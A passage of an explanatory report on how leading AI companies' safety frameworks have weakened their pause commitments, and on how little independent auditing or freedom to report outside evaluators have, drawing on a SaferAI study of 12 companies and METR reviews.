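The institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened their promises to pause. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, told the Future of Life Institute that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The evidence that promises were weakened is strong for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It is weaker for OpenAI, which added a clause on rivals' models but still promises to halt at its Critical level.

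Anthropic, OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have instead supported a joint slowdown or pause. The institute points out that they would slow down or pause only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify. The companies have not defined what would start or end such a pause, or who would decide.

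For now, developers usually evaluate themselves. Seven of the 12 companies in SaferAI's study scored zero for internal audits of AI risk. Outside audits were somewhat more common. G42 promised one every year, and Anthropic promised roughly annual reviews of whether it had followed its procedures, but not of whether the results were safe. At Naver, the board or its risk management committee makes the final decision. This is more independent than leaving it to the chief executive, but the decision is still made inside the company.

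None of the 12 companies promised in its framework to let external evaluators report their findings without interference. METR's later reviews of Anthropic's risk reports were a partial exception, because METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had removed something.
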